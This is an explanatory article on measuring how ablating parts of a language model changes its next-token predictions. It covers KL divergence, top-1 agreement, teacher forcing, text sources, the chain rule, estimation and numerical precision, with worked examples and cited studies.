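# Comparing ablated and intact language models on identical text: KL divergence and top-1 agreement

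## What is compared when part of a language model is removed

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To learn what a component of the network contributes, researchers often ablate it, meaning they remove it or replace it with a neutral value. They then run the original network (the *intact model*) and the altered one (the *ablated model*) on the same text and compare their predictions at every position. They usually summarise the comparison with two numbers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models have the same most likely next token.

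### From text to a next-token distribution

Language models work on tokens, which can be words, word fragments, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial for non-specialists. The network computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. To predict the next token, it multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row produces a raw score for its token, called a logit. The rows stay fixed after training, but the vector depends on the text so far, so a token can score high after one sentence and low after another.

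Logits can be negative and add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only the gaps between logits matter here. Adding 1 to all three would leave the probabilities as they were, a point that Heimersheim and Nanda make in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), and it is one reason to compare two models by their probabilities and not by their raw scores.

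The result is the next-token distribution. For example, a figure in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a model that, after the prefix "So long and thanks for", assigns probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

To generate text, a system has to pick a token from the distribution, and there are two basic ways to do it. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) it always takes A. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks A about 60% of the time and C about 10%. Many systems also divide the logits by a number, the temperature, before applying softmax. As the temperature falls towards zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and as it grows without bound, every token becomes equally likely (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with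 decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). The system then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

The comparison is between the distributions themselves, before any word is picked from them. Two models can give clearly different distributions and still produce the same word under greedy decoding. A single pass over a fixed text gives a distribution at every position, because each position has its own vector and so its own prediction of what comes next. Feeding a model a fixed text like this is called teacher forcing, which the next section covers.

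### Three ways to take a part out

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The heads and blocks add their outputs to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and the model computes its final logits from that stream. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can remove the output of one head or block and still run the rest of the model.

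The simplest case is removing a single attention head. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, set the head's output to zero at every token position, leave all other parameters unchanged and do no further training. One of their models, SmolLM3, has 576 heads, 16 in each of 36 layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares this kind of removal to a knockout experiment in genetics, in which biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. It also distinguishes two versions, because removing a head changes the input to later heads and can therefore change which positions they attend to. A "full" ablation allows those changes, while a "pattern-preserving" ablation fixes the later heads' attention patterns at their values in the intact model, so that the removal affects those heads' outputs but not where they attend. "The model without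 this head" can therefore mean either of two ablated models, which make different predictions.

An ablation can also target a direction. Researchers often find that some behaviour or concept corresponds to a particular direction in the space of the residual stream, and that direction need not belong to any one head or layer. To remove it they subtract from each vector $h$ its component along the unit vector $\hat{v}$:

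$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

For example, projecting $\hat{v} = (1, 0)$ out of $h = (3, 4)$ gives $(0, 4)$, which removes whatever the first coordinate encoded and leaves the second unchanged. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on an 80-layer model. The experimenters fitted the direction at layer 40 but projected it out at all 80 layers, because later layers can write the component back in if it is removed at only one.

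Skipping a whole layer is the bluntest of the three, since the residual stream passes from the layer below to the layer above with nothing added. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, did this to every layer in turn in eight models of the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They compared each ablated model with its intact version by KL divergence and by how often the top prediction stayed the same. Skipping the first layer ruined the predictions, spreading probability over many tokens with no strong favourite, but skipping a middle layer changed the predictions surprisingly little. These models are small by present standards (the largest had 6.9 billion parameters), so the finding is better evidence about the method than about current systems.

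In each case, the removed quantity has to be replaced with another value, such as zero or the component's average value over a dataset. A later section on control ablations explains how to choose.

### Quantisation and pruning

Engineers alter models too, usually to reduce the memory and computation they need. Quantisation stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits, which makes every number in the network slightly inaccurate. The label W8A16 means 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Pruning deletes weights, or whole rows and columns of weight matrices, that seem to matter little. Dropping the last few layers is also a compression method, and is the same operation as the layer skipping described above.

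All of these comparisons run two models on the same text and compare their next-token distributions, but their aims differ. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal of compression as a drop-in replacement for the original model, so any distance from the original is undesirable. For someone studying what a component does, the distance is often the result of interest. For instance, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) takes a larger KL divergence after ablating attention heads to indicate that those heads had a larger causal effect on the output.

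Much of the careful work on these measures comes from research on model compression, and it only partly applies to ablation. Quantisation introduces small errors throughout the network, whereas an ablation makes one localised and sometimes large change. The two may therefore have different consequences even when they produce the same average KL divergence.

### Fidelity and capability

An ablated model can be evaluated for fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the intact model, or for capability, meaning how well it does some task. Dutta and colleagues draw the same distinction between "distance metrics" and "capability metrics". KL divergence and top-1 agreement measure fidelity because they compare the ablated model's predictions only with the intact model's, whether or not those are correct. Test accuracy measures capability and requires an answer key.

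Perplexity also measures capability, although people sometimes read it as a measure of similarity. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens in a text, and lower is better. Two models can predict differently and still have the same perplexity, because gains and losses in log-probability can cancel in the average. For example, if the intact model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, and the ablated model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the product is 0.16 and the perplexity is 2.5 for both models.

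Gains and losses cancel in accuracy as well. Dutta and colleagues ran six quantisation schemes on seven benchmarks and found accuracy within 2% of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes, called correctness flips, exclude answers that moved from one wrong option to another, so they understate how many answers changed. The same pattern appeared in the experiment closest to a true ablation, which dropped layers from the end of Llama2-13b. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed, while accuracy stayed roughly level.

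Removing part of a model can make it more accurate while making its outputs less like the intact model's. Nguyen and colleagues looked for attention heads whose removal makes a model better at a task. They scored every head of SmolLM3 individually on 2,000 arithmetic questions, kept the ten best candidates, tried all pairs and triples among them, and fixed the best set before testing it on 1,000 new questions. Removing that set raised accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%, a net gain of 131 correct answers, so the ablated model must have corrected at least 131 of the intact model's errors. They report no KL divergence for this experiment, but each corrected answer differs from the intact model's, so scoring the ablation only on fidelity would penalize the corrections.

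The same paper gives a small worked example of how training could leave behind a harmful component. Two tasks share an input feature, whose correct weight is 0 for the first task and $a$ for the second. A network trained on both learns a weight of $a/2$, which gives a squared error of $a^2/4$ on each task. If training put that feature in a head that carries nothing else the tasks need, deleting the head reduces the error on the first task to zero but raises the error on the second to $a^2$, so the network is worse overall. Nguyen and colleagues say that this is one possible mechanism and that they have not shown it at work in SmolLM3. The arithmetic gain was the largest of the twelve they report; most of the others are between one and three percentage points.

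Other work also finds improvements. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing a small number of heads gave a 15-billion-parameter model as many as 271 more correct predictions on one task, but zeroing more heads eventually made performance collapse. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, from 69.0% to 93.2% by skipping layers alone. That gain should be heavily discounted, because they searched for a different set of layers for each question and used the correct answer to guide the search. On a multiple-choice test, a search with many attempts will sometimes land on the right option by luck. The result shows that skipping layers can turn wrong answers into right ones, but not that any one ablated model beats the intact one.

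Two models that give identical distributions at every position of every text have identical capabilities under the same decoding rule, but equal test scores are weak evidence that the distributions match. This is a good reason to measure fidelity. Measuring fidelity also requires no answer key. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* uses KL divergence partly because open-ended prompts have no single correct reply to score. However, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, KL divergence penalises every deviation, whether it makes the output better or worse, so it includes a good deal of variation that the researcher may not care about.

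### A running example

The three-token vocabulary from earlier will serve for the rest of the discussion. At some position in a text the intact model's distribution over A, B and C is

p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)

and after an ablation the distribution at the same position is

q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

With C's logit held at 0, ablation lowers A's logit from 1.79 to 1.61 and raises B's from 1.10 to 1.39. The ablated model's prediction is worse than the intact model's if the next token in the text is A and better if it is B, but the distance between p and q is the same in both cases.

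KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the intact and ablated models' probabilities for each token, then averages these logarithms using the intact model's probabilities as weights. A given proportional change to A's probability therefore counts for more than the same change to C's. Top-1 agreement depends only on which token is most probable in each distribution. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. The margin is A's lead over B in the intact model, so it depends only on p. It indicates how much room the ablation had to shift probability before a different token became the most probable.

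## Why both models must read the same text

In the running example, p and q are comparable because both models have read the same tokens up to that position. If each model wrote its own text, a position-by-position comparison of the two texts would mean very little after the first word on which they differed.

### How two replies drift apart

Suppose both models receive the question "What is 7 + 5?". For the first word of the reply, the intact model gives "The" a probability of 0.48 and "It" 0.45. The ablation swaps the two probabilities, changing each by only 0.03. Under greedy decoding, the intact model then writes "The answer is 12" and the ablated model writes "It is 12". If each word is one token, the replies disagree at all four positions, although both are correct.

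| Position | Intact model's reply | Ablated model's reply | Ablated model's first choice after the intact model's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | It | It |
| 2 | answer | is | answer |
| 3 | is | 12 | is |
| 4 | 12 | (end) | 12 |

The last column gives the ablated model's first choices when it reads the intact model's reply instead of its own. They now differ from the intact model's at one position out of four, which describes the effect of the ablation much better.

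Comparing whole distributions instead of single words does not solve the problem. At position 2 of the free replies, the intact model predicts what follows "The", and the ablated model predicts what follows "It". The intact model alone would give very different distributions in those two contexts, so the KL divergence would be large even if the ablation had no effect at that position. This problem is called drift. After the texts differ in one token, every later prediction starts from a different context, so the measured distance mixes the effects of the ablation and the context.

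A single token can affect a model's later output. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open-weight models pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?". He wrote the first answer himself, as "Yes" in one version of the conversation and "No" in the other, and left everything else the same. Changing that token shifted the models' answers to the second question, with no ablation involved.

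Sampling makes drift worse. With the probabilities above, two sampled replies from the intact model would begin with different words more than half the time, so comparing free replies would show differences even between two runs of the same model. Lining up the matching words, pairing "is" with "is" and "12" with "12", works for a four-word reply but not for a page of prose, and the paired words would still have different text before them.

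### Teacher forcing

The remedy is to take the choice of words away from both models:

1. Fix a list of tokens, here the question followed by "The answer is 12". This is the forced text.
2. Run the intact model once on the whole list and keep its next-token distribution at every position.
3. Run the ablated model once on the same list and keep its distributions.
4. Compare the two distributions at each position, and average over the positions of interest (often the reply without the question).

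At each position, a model outputs a distribution over the next token, so the distribution at the end of the question covers the position of "The", and the one at "The" covers the position of "answer". Each model then receives the next token on the list, whatever it predicted. If the ablated model predicts "It" at the start of the reply, the comparison counts that as a difference, but the model still receives "The", so both models make their next prediction from the same text.

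A single run is enough because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the "12" at the end of the list cannot affect the prediction made at "is". A model can process 100 fixed tokens in parallel in one pass, instead of the 100 successive steps it would need to generate them.

The same procedure can compare one unaltered model with itself under different conditions. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) presented each of 75 texts to a model as a message in three conversational roles, ran the model once on each version, and compared the next-token distributions at the positions the versions shared. Each text was the same in all three roles, so any difference between the distributions came from the role.

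Teacher forcing began as a training method for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry their state forward, so an early wrong output can spoil everything after it. Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the technique. In a passage reproduced on the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery, they define it as replacing a unit's actual output with the teacher's value in later computation, whenever such a value exists, and say that the practice was already frequent. Pearlmutter (1988), in *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, cites Williams and Zipser's technical report of November 1988 and relays their finding that the technique radically shortened learning time. Pearlmutter also adapted it to continuous-time networks by adding a force that holds the output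 units on the desired path and training the network to minimize that force.

Comparing two models uses teacher forcing, but without updating any weights. Neither KL divergence nor top-1 agreement measures correctness, so the forced text doesn't need to be correct, as long as it is the same for both models.

### What remains unequal

Teacher forcing gives both models the same input text, but their internal states can still differ. An ablation can change a prediction by acting at the position where the model makes it, or by altering the state at an earlier position that later positions attend to. Teacher forcing prevents only the effect specific to free generation, where an ablation can also change the words the model writes and so change its later input.

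For example, an early head might mark "Maria" as the subject of a sentence, and a later head might retrieve that mark ten words further on, where the model has to predict "she". Zeroing the early head at every position removes the mark and makes the prediction worse. If the experimenter zeroes it only at the position of the prediction, the later head can still retrieve the mark, even though the tokens are identical in both cases.

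Ablating a component at every position shows how a model without it predicts, and this is what people usually mean by "the ablated model". Ablating it only at the scored position isolates its effect at the moment of prediction, leaving earlier positions intact. In the simplest implementation, this second procedure needs a separate run for every scored position, because a position ablated in one run has to be intact in the next. For a head in the last layer, the two procedures give the same prediction because no later attention layer can carry the change from one position to another.

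Armstrong's experiment shows this transfer between positions. He took the difference between the model's internal vectors for "Yes" and "No" at the first answer token, and added it to the "No" conversation at that token in a single layer. In early layers this reproduced the whole effect of the first answer on the second. In later layers it reproduced less and less, because information from the original vector had already reached later positions. In the Qwen models the effect stayed near its full size until 35–65% of the way through the network and then fell steeply, while in the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models it began to fall at 15–30%. The effect of an ablation at an earlier token on later predictions therefore depends on the layer and the model family.

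Another of Armstrong's results shows how much an ablation's effect can depend on a single position. Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. This token is called an attention sink. Armstrong removed the direction that carried the first answer's influence, replacing the component with its average value at every position across a band of layers, and measured perplexity on ordinary encyclopaedia text. For Gemma-2-27B, perplexity rose by 1,440%. When he spared the first token and ablated everywhere else, it rose by 10%. In the other 18 instruction-tuned models, it rose by at most 1.3% when he spared the first token, and the ablation still removed at least 86% of the effect it targeted. Most of the damage in Gemma-2-27B therefore came from disturbing the sink, but someone who saw only the 1,440% rise would conclude that the model depends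 heavily on this direction for ordinary text. Researchers who report an ablation should therefore state which positions it covered.

Some interventions do not affect later positions through attention. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steer a model by adding a vector to its internal state, whereas ablation removes something from it. They add the vector just before the final matrix that produces the logits, after all the attention layers have run. A change at one position can then affect later predictions only by changing the words the model writes, so on forced text it would have no effect beyond its own position. Most ablations act earlier in the network, so their effects spread to later positions, and positions late in a long text have more altered context than positions near the start.

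### Where the forced text comes from

An experimenter can give both models natural text, text that the intact model generated, or text that the ablated model generated. The mean KL divergence between the same two models can change depending on which text they read.

Natural text has the advantage that neither model helped write it, and the same passages can be used for any number of models. Felicio (2026) used it partly out of necessity in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, a study of compression rather than of ablation for its own sake. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, tend to loop under greedy decoding, so for them she scored the actual continuation of each Wikipedia excerpt. The drawback is that natural text may be unlike anything the model would write. A chat model seldom produces encyclopaedia prose, and its behaviour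 on such prose may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a conversation.

Text generated by the intact model tests both models in contexts that the intact model actually reaches. Felicio built her other test texts this way, by letting each uncompressed model answer prompts from school mathematics problems, multiple-choice exams and similar sources. Different ablations of the same model can also share the text, which makes their scores comparable. If the decoding was greedy, the forced token is always the intact model's first choice, so top-1 agreement is how often the ablated model would have written the same next token. But this text never contains the contexts that only the ablated model would produce. If a model tends to repeat itself after ablation, the test hides this, because the model gets a fluent prefix from the intact model at every position (a later section deals with this).

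The ablated model's output does contain those contexts, but each ablation produces its own text, so a difference between two ablations' scores may come from the text rather than the ablations. A badly damaged model can also score better than it should. If it repeats one word over and over, the intact model may well predict another repetition when given that text, and the two models would agree closely even though the output is useless.

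When the change to the model is small, it matters less which model generated the text. Entesari and colleagues prove a version of this for their steering vectors. They approximate the gradient of the KL divergence between whole responses (how fast it grows as the vectors change) with a simpler quantity computed on text from the unsteered model. Halving all the vectors roughly halves the gradient but cuts the bound on the error to about a quarter, so the approximation improves as the vectors shrink. The proof holds for responses of fixed length, and they note that it guarantees nothing for large interventions. Skipping a layer or removing many heads is often a large intervention, so the choice of text still matters for ablation.

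### From single positions to whole texts

A per-position KL compares two models' predictions of one token. A language model also assigns a probability to every possible text by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it, so KL can compare two models' distributions over whole texts. The chain rule for KL divergence relates the per-position KLs to the whole-text KL.

The rule is a textbook fact about any pair of random quantities. As *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) summarises it, one first compares the distributions of the first quantity and then compares those of the second quantity given the first. Repeating this for every token gives

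$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' distributions over whole texts, $y$ is a text sampled from the intact model, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of it before position $t$. The KL between whole texts is the expected sum of the per-position KLs, provided that the prefixes come from the intact model.

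The probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so the logarithm of $P(y)/Q(y)$ is a sum with one term per token. KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over texts drawn from $P$. For a given prefix, averaging the next term over the intact model's next-token distribution gives the per-position KL.

The running example shows why the prefixes matter. Take texts of two tokens. At the first position the intact model has p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the ablated model has q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), for which the KL divergence is about 0.023 nats (the next section gives the calculation). Suppose the KL at the second position depends on the first token: 0.01 after A, 0.50 after B and 0.10 after C. The KL between the two models' distributions over whole texts is then

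0.023 + 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.189.

Greedy decoding always begins with A, so its sum is 0.023 + 0.01 = 0.033, less than a fifth of the true value. It never reaches B, where the models disagree most. Using more prompts does not correct this, because each prompt still contributes only its greedy path. A natural text beginning with B would give 0.523, and one beginning with C would give 0.123. Over many natural texts, the result would depend on how often human writers choose each token, not on the intact model's probabilities.

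Prefixes sampled from the ablated model give 0.023 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.238, which is not the KL between whole texts in either direction. To get a whole-text KL from the ablated model's text, one must also reverse the per-position KLs, so that they run from the ablated distribution to the intact one. The total is then $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$. Work on fine-tuning and steering often uses this direction, with the altered model first. For instance, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) defines the sequence-level divergence with text sampled from the model in training. KL figures from that work and from ablation studies can therefore measure different things.

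Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so the KL divergence has to be estimated from samples. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compare two ways of doing this. The simple method samples texts from the first model and averages the logarithm of $P(y)/Q(y)$, using only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. The per-position method computes the full KL divergence at every position of the same texts and adds up the results. Both are correct on average, but the per-position estimate is never negative, unlike the simple one, and its variance is never larger. They tested both methods on a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning on film reviews (not on an ablation), with 512 prompts and 4,000 samples for each. Both methods gave an average of 6.76. With one sample per estimate, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple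 method and 0.11 for the per-position method. Step 4 of the teacher-forcing procedure already computes per-position KLs, so an experimenter who samples the forced text from the intact model gets the better estimate without extra computation.

It is sometimes possible to correct for text that came from a source other than the intact model. Amini and colleagues show how to do this for samples from a third model, by weighting each text by its probability under the intact model divided by its probability under the third model. The correction requires the source's probabilities, and the source must be able to produce every text that the intact model can. It doesn't work for natural text, because nobody knows the probability with which a human author would have written it. It also doesn't work for greedy text, because greedy decoding produces only one text per prompt, and no weighting can recover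 the texts it never produces.

Mean KL on greedy or natural text is still a valid average over the contexts in that text, and for many purposes that is enough. But multiplying it by the number of tokens does not give the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole replies.

### A study of "synergistic" attention heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues feed the ablated model the tokens that the intact model generated, so that the comparison focuses on differences between the two models' distributions "rather than on compounding effects due to differing input sequences".

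They ask whether some components matter more because of how those components combine information. Two sources are redundant to the extent that either one alone provides the same information, and synergistic to the extent that they provide information only together. Depth perception is their example of synergy, since neither eye alone gives the full three-dimensional picture. They wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories that range from correcting grammar to writing a scene of consolation. The intact model generated a 100-token response to each prompt, and they recorded the size of every attention head's output at each token, which gave each head a series of 100 numbers per response. They used these series to estimate the synergy and redundancy of every pair of heads. They then averaged each head's values over all its pairs and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.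 The most synergistic heads were mainly in the middle layers.

The ablation experiment tested whether this ranking, which they had computed on the intact model, predicts what happens when heads are removed. They removed heads cumulatively, starting with the most synergistic, and measured the mean KL from the intact to the ablated model over the response tokens only. For comparison, they also removed heads in five random orders. They did this for models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In a fourth model, DeepSeek V2 Lite Chat, they instead removed experts, which are alternative feed-forward blocks. The model uses only a few of them for each token.

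In all four models, removing components in order of synergy moved the predictions further from the intact model's than removing them in random order. Drift cannot explain the gap, because both orders used the intact model's responses. But the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while a random selection is spread over the whole network, so the gap could reflect where the heads are rather than how they combine information (a later section discusses how to match such controls). The result also has to be reconciled with the finding of Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark that skipping a middle layer changes the predictions surprisingly little. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that middle layers look dispensable only on tasks that require little integration of information. That does not fully explain the finding, because Lad and colleagues measured KL divergence as well as task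 scores. A simpler explanation is that a model can compensate for one missing layer but not for the loss of many heads across several layers.

The methods section gives the length of the responses but not the decoding rule. Multiplying the mean KL by 100 estimates the divergence between the two models' distributions over 100-token responses if the intact model sampled the responses at a temperature of 1, but not if it decoded greedily. The comparison between the synergistic and random orders is fair in both cases because they share the same text.

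A further experiment measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, after adding random Gaussian noise to selected heads instead of ablating them. The researchers added the noise to the weights that form each head's queries and the weights that write its output. For DeepSeek, they added it to all the weights of the chosen experts. Disturbing the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy much more than disturbing random heads, and disturbing the most redundant heads reduced it least. This is consistent with the idea that the heads with the largest effect on KL are also needed to solve problems, but does not confirm it, because the heads were not ablated.

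A zeroed head adds nothing to the residual stream, while a noisy head still adds output that is partly wrong. Either could disrupt later layers more. The paper's discussion nonetheless describes the MATH result as damage from "ablating synergistic components". The KL curves show that ablating these heads changes the predictions on forced text, and the MATH scores show that corrupting them with noise harms problem-solving. Connecting the two results would require MATH scores after ablation, or KL divergences under the same noise.

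## KL divergence at each position and its average

At each position of the forced text, the per-position KL from the intact model's distribution p to the ablated model's distribution q is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. In the running example, p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so the calculation is

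0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.1094 − 0.0863 + 0 = 0.0231.

KL divergence computed with the natural logarithm is in nats. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits, so the same divergence is 0.033 bits.

A single term can be negative, as B's is here, but the sum never is. The sum is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A token with zero probability under the intact model adds nothing. If the ablated model gives zero probability to a token with nonzero probability under the intact model, the divergence is infinite. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but a computer can round a very small probability down to zero, so it is safer to work with log-probabilities throughout.

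A token's surprisal under a model is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the next token is sampled from the intact model's distribution p, then per-position KL is the average amount by which the token's surprisal under the ablated model exceeds its surprisal under the intact model.

### Which model comes first

KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping p and q in the running example gives 0.0239 nats instead of 0.0231. The two values are close because the distributions are similar, but they diverge when one model gives a token almost no probability and the other gives it a substantial probability.

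If an ablation nearly removes C, so that q = (0.65, 0.349, 0.001), the divergence with the intact model first is 0.37 nats, mainly because the formula weights C's hundredfold drop by the intact model's probability of 0.1. With the ablated model first, that weight is only 0.001, and the divergence is 0.10 nats. If the two distributions are swapped, so that the intact model gives C a probability of 0.001 and the ablation raises it to 0.1, the two divergences also swap, and the standard direction gives only 0.10 nats.

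Putting the intact model first gives most weight to the loss of tokens that the intact model would have used. This usually suits ablation studies, which measure what the model can no longer predict. It also keeps the weights the same for every ablation of the same model, and it is the direction that adds up to the whole-text KL when the intact model wrote the text. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) also puts the undisturbed run first for activation patching, a related technique that copies internal values from one run of a model into another. The standard direction penalizes an ablated model fairly lightly for starting to produce tokens the intact model would avoid, so the reverse direction is worth reporting as well when that is a concern.

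### Small changes and large ones

For small changes, KL has a simpler form. Let $e_v$ be the amount by which the ablation changes the logit of token $v$. By the softmax formula, q(v) is p(v) multiplied by $\exp(e_v)$ and then divided by a total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the definition gives an exact expression:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \log\Big(\sum_v p(v)\, e^{e_v}\Big) - \sum_v p(v)\, e_v$$

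The second sum is the average logit change, weighted by p. When the changes are small, expanding the first term produces the same average plus half the variance, and the averages cancel:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(e)$$

In the running example, the logit changes are −0.182 for A, +0.288 for B and 0 for C. Their variance under p is 0.0442, and half of that, 0.0221, is about 4% below the exact KL divergence of 0.0231. Park, Park and Xia (2026), in *PAIR*, write the same approximation in matrix form, as ½ eᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)e, and use it to weight two language models when combining their predictions.

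Because the form is a variance, adding the same amount to every logit has no effect, changing the logits of very improbable tokens has little effect, and doubling a small disturbance roughly quadruples KL. In the running example, doubling the logit changes raises KL from 0.0231 to 0.0950, a factor of 4.1. So if ablating one head gives a KL of 0.04 and ablating another gives 0.01, the first ablation moved the logits about twice as far.

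KL stops growing with the square of the logit changes when those changes get large. At ten times the original changes KL is 1.94 nats, and at twenty times it is 5.01, only 2.6 times as much. By then q puts nearly all its probability on B, and KL grows linearly as the other tokens' logits fall further below B's. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports experiments in this range, on steering rather than ablation. It fits KL as a linear function of steering strength at strengths of 5, 10 and 20, and treats a KL of 12 or more as a sign that the intervention has disrupted the model. Three points per line are weak evidence of linearity, but a KL of 12 is far outside the small-change range.

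Ablating each head separately takes one run per head, so researchers often estimate the effects from a gradient instead. Attribution patching takes the gradient of some measure with respect to a component's output and multiplies it by the change that the ablation would make to that output. As the small-change form implies, this estimate is always zero when the measure is KL. The intact model's KL from itself is zero, which is the lowest possible value, and the gradient at a minimum is zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) gives this as its reason for using task-specific measures.

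Taking gradients part of the way towards the ablated model avoids the problem. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes one such method, EAP-IG-KL, which uses integrated gradients of KL (the average of the gradients at several points along the path). If the logit changes in the running example grow steadily from zero to full size, the slope of KL is 0 at the start and 0.0470 at the end. These slopes average 0.0235, close to the true KL of 0.0231, whereas the starting slope alone gives an estimate of 0.

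Small divergences are also hard to compute accurately. In the running example, two terms of about 0.1 partly cancel, leaving 0.0231. If the logit changes were a thousand times smaller, the terms would shrink by about the same factor, but the remainder would shrink by a factor of about a million, to around 0.00000002. That is below the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on numbers near 1, so the computed divergence would be mostly noise and might be negative.

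In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in PyTorch on millions of pairs of distributions whose true divergence they could bound exactly. For the standard one-variable distributions in ordinary parameter ranges, more than 85% of 32-bit results were wrong by at least 1% when the true KL was near 10⁻⁷. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same happened when the true KL was near 10⁻³, a value that a real ablation could easily produce. The errors affected between 19% and 59% of the scores in a circuit analysis of GPT-2 models.

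Replacing negative results with zero, as is usually advised, hides the problem and biases an average upwards, because it removes downward errors but keeps upward ones. PyTorch's function for comparing two lists of probabilities becomes accurate in 64-bit arithmetic, but it can't correct log-probabilities that were rounded before it received them. Yang and colleagues therefore compute KL directly from the differences between the two models' logits. Even a perfect calculation leaves the noise floor, which a later section covers.

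### Averaging over positions

Mean KL is the sum of the per-position KLs divided by the number of scored positions. Two ablations, each scored on 1,000 positions, can both have a mean KL of about 0.051 nats with different values at each position. The first might give 0.001 nats at 990 positions and 5 nats at the other 10, while the second gives 0.051 nats at all 1,000.

The first ablation leaves the model almost unchanged on 99% of the text but makes it fail severely on the rest, while the second shifts every prediction a little. A KL of 5 nats is a severe failure. If the intact model is certain of the next token, the ablated model gives that token a probability of 0.7%. We would expect the first pattern if the component under study does something specific, such as closing brackets or recalling dates.

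The median distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.001 for the first and 0.051 for the second. But the median alone would make the first ablation look harmless, so a high percentile is needed too. The 95th percentile is not high enough in this example, because it is still 0.001 for the first ablation, while the 99.5th is 5.

Means for individual documents show whether the large values occur together, which percentiles don't show. Suppose the 1,000 positions come from 20 documents of 50 positions each. If all ten failures fall in one document, its mean is 1.0 and every other document's is 0.001, which suggests that the ablated model fails on a particular kind of text. If the failures fall in ten different documents, those ten have means of about 0.10, which suggests that the model fails on some token or construction that appears occasionally in all kinds of text. When documents differ in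 length, the researcher also has to choose between averaging over positions, which gives long documents more weight, and averaging the document means, which weights all documents equally.

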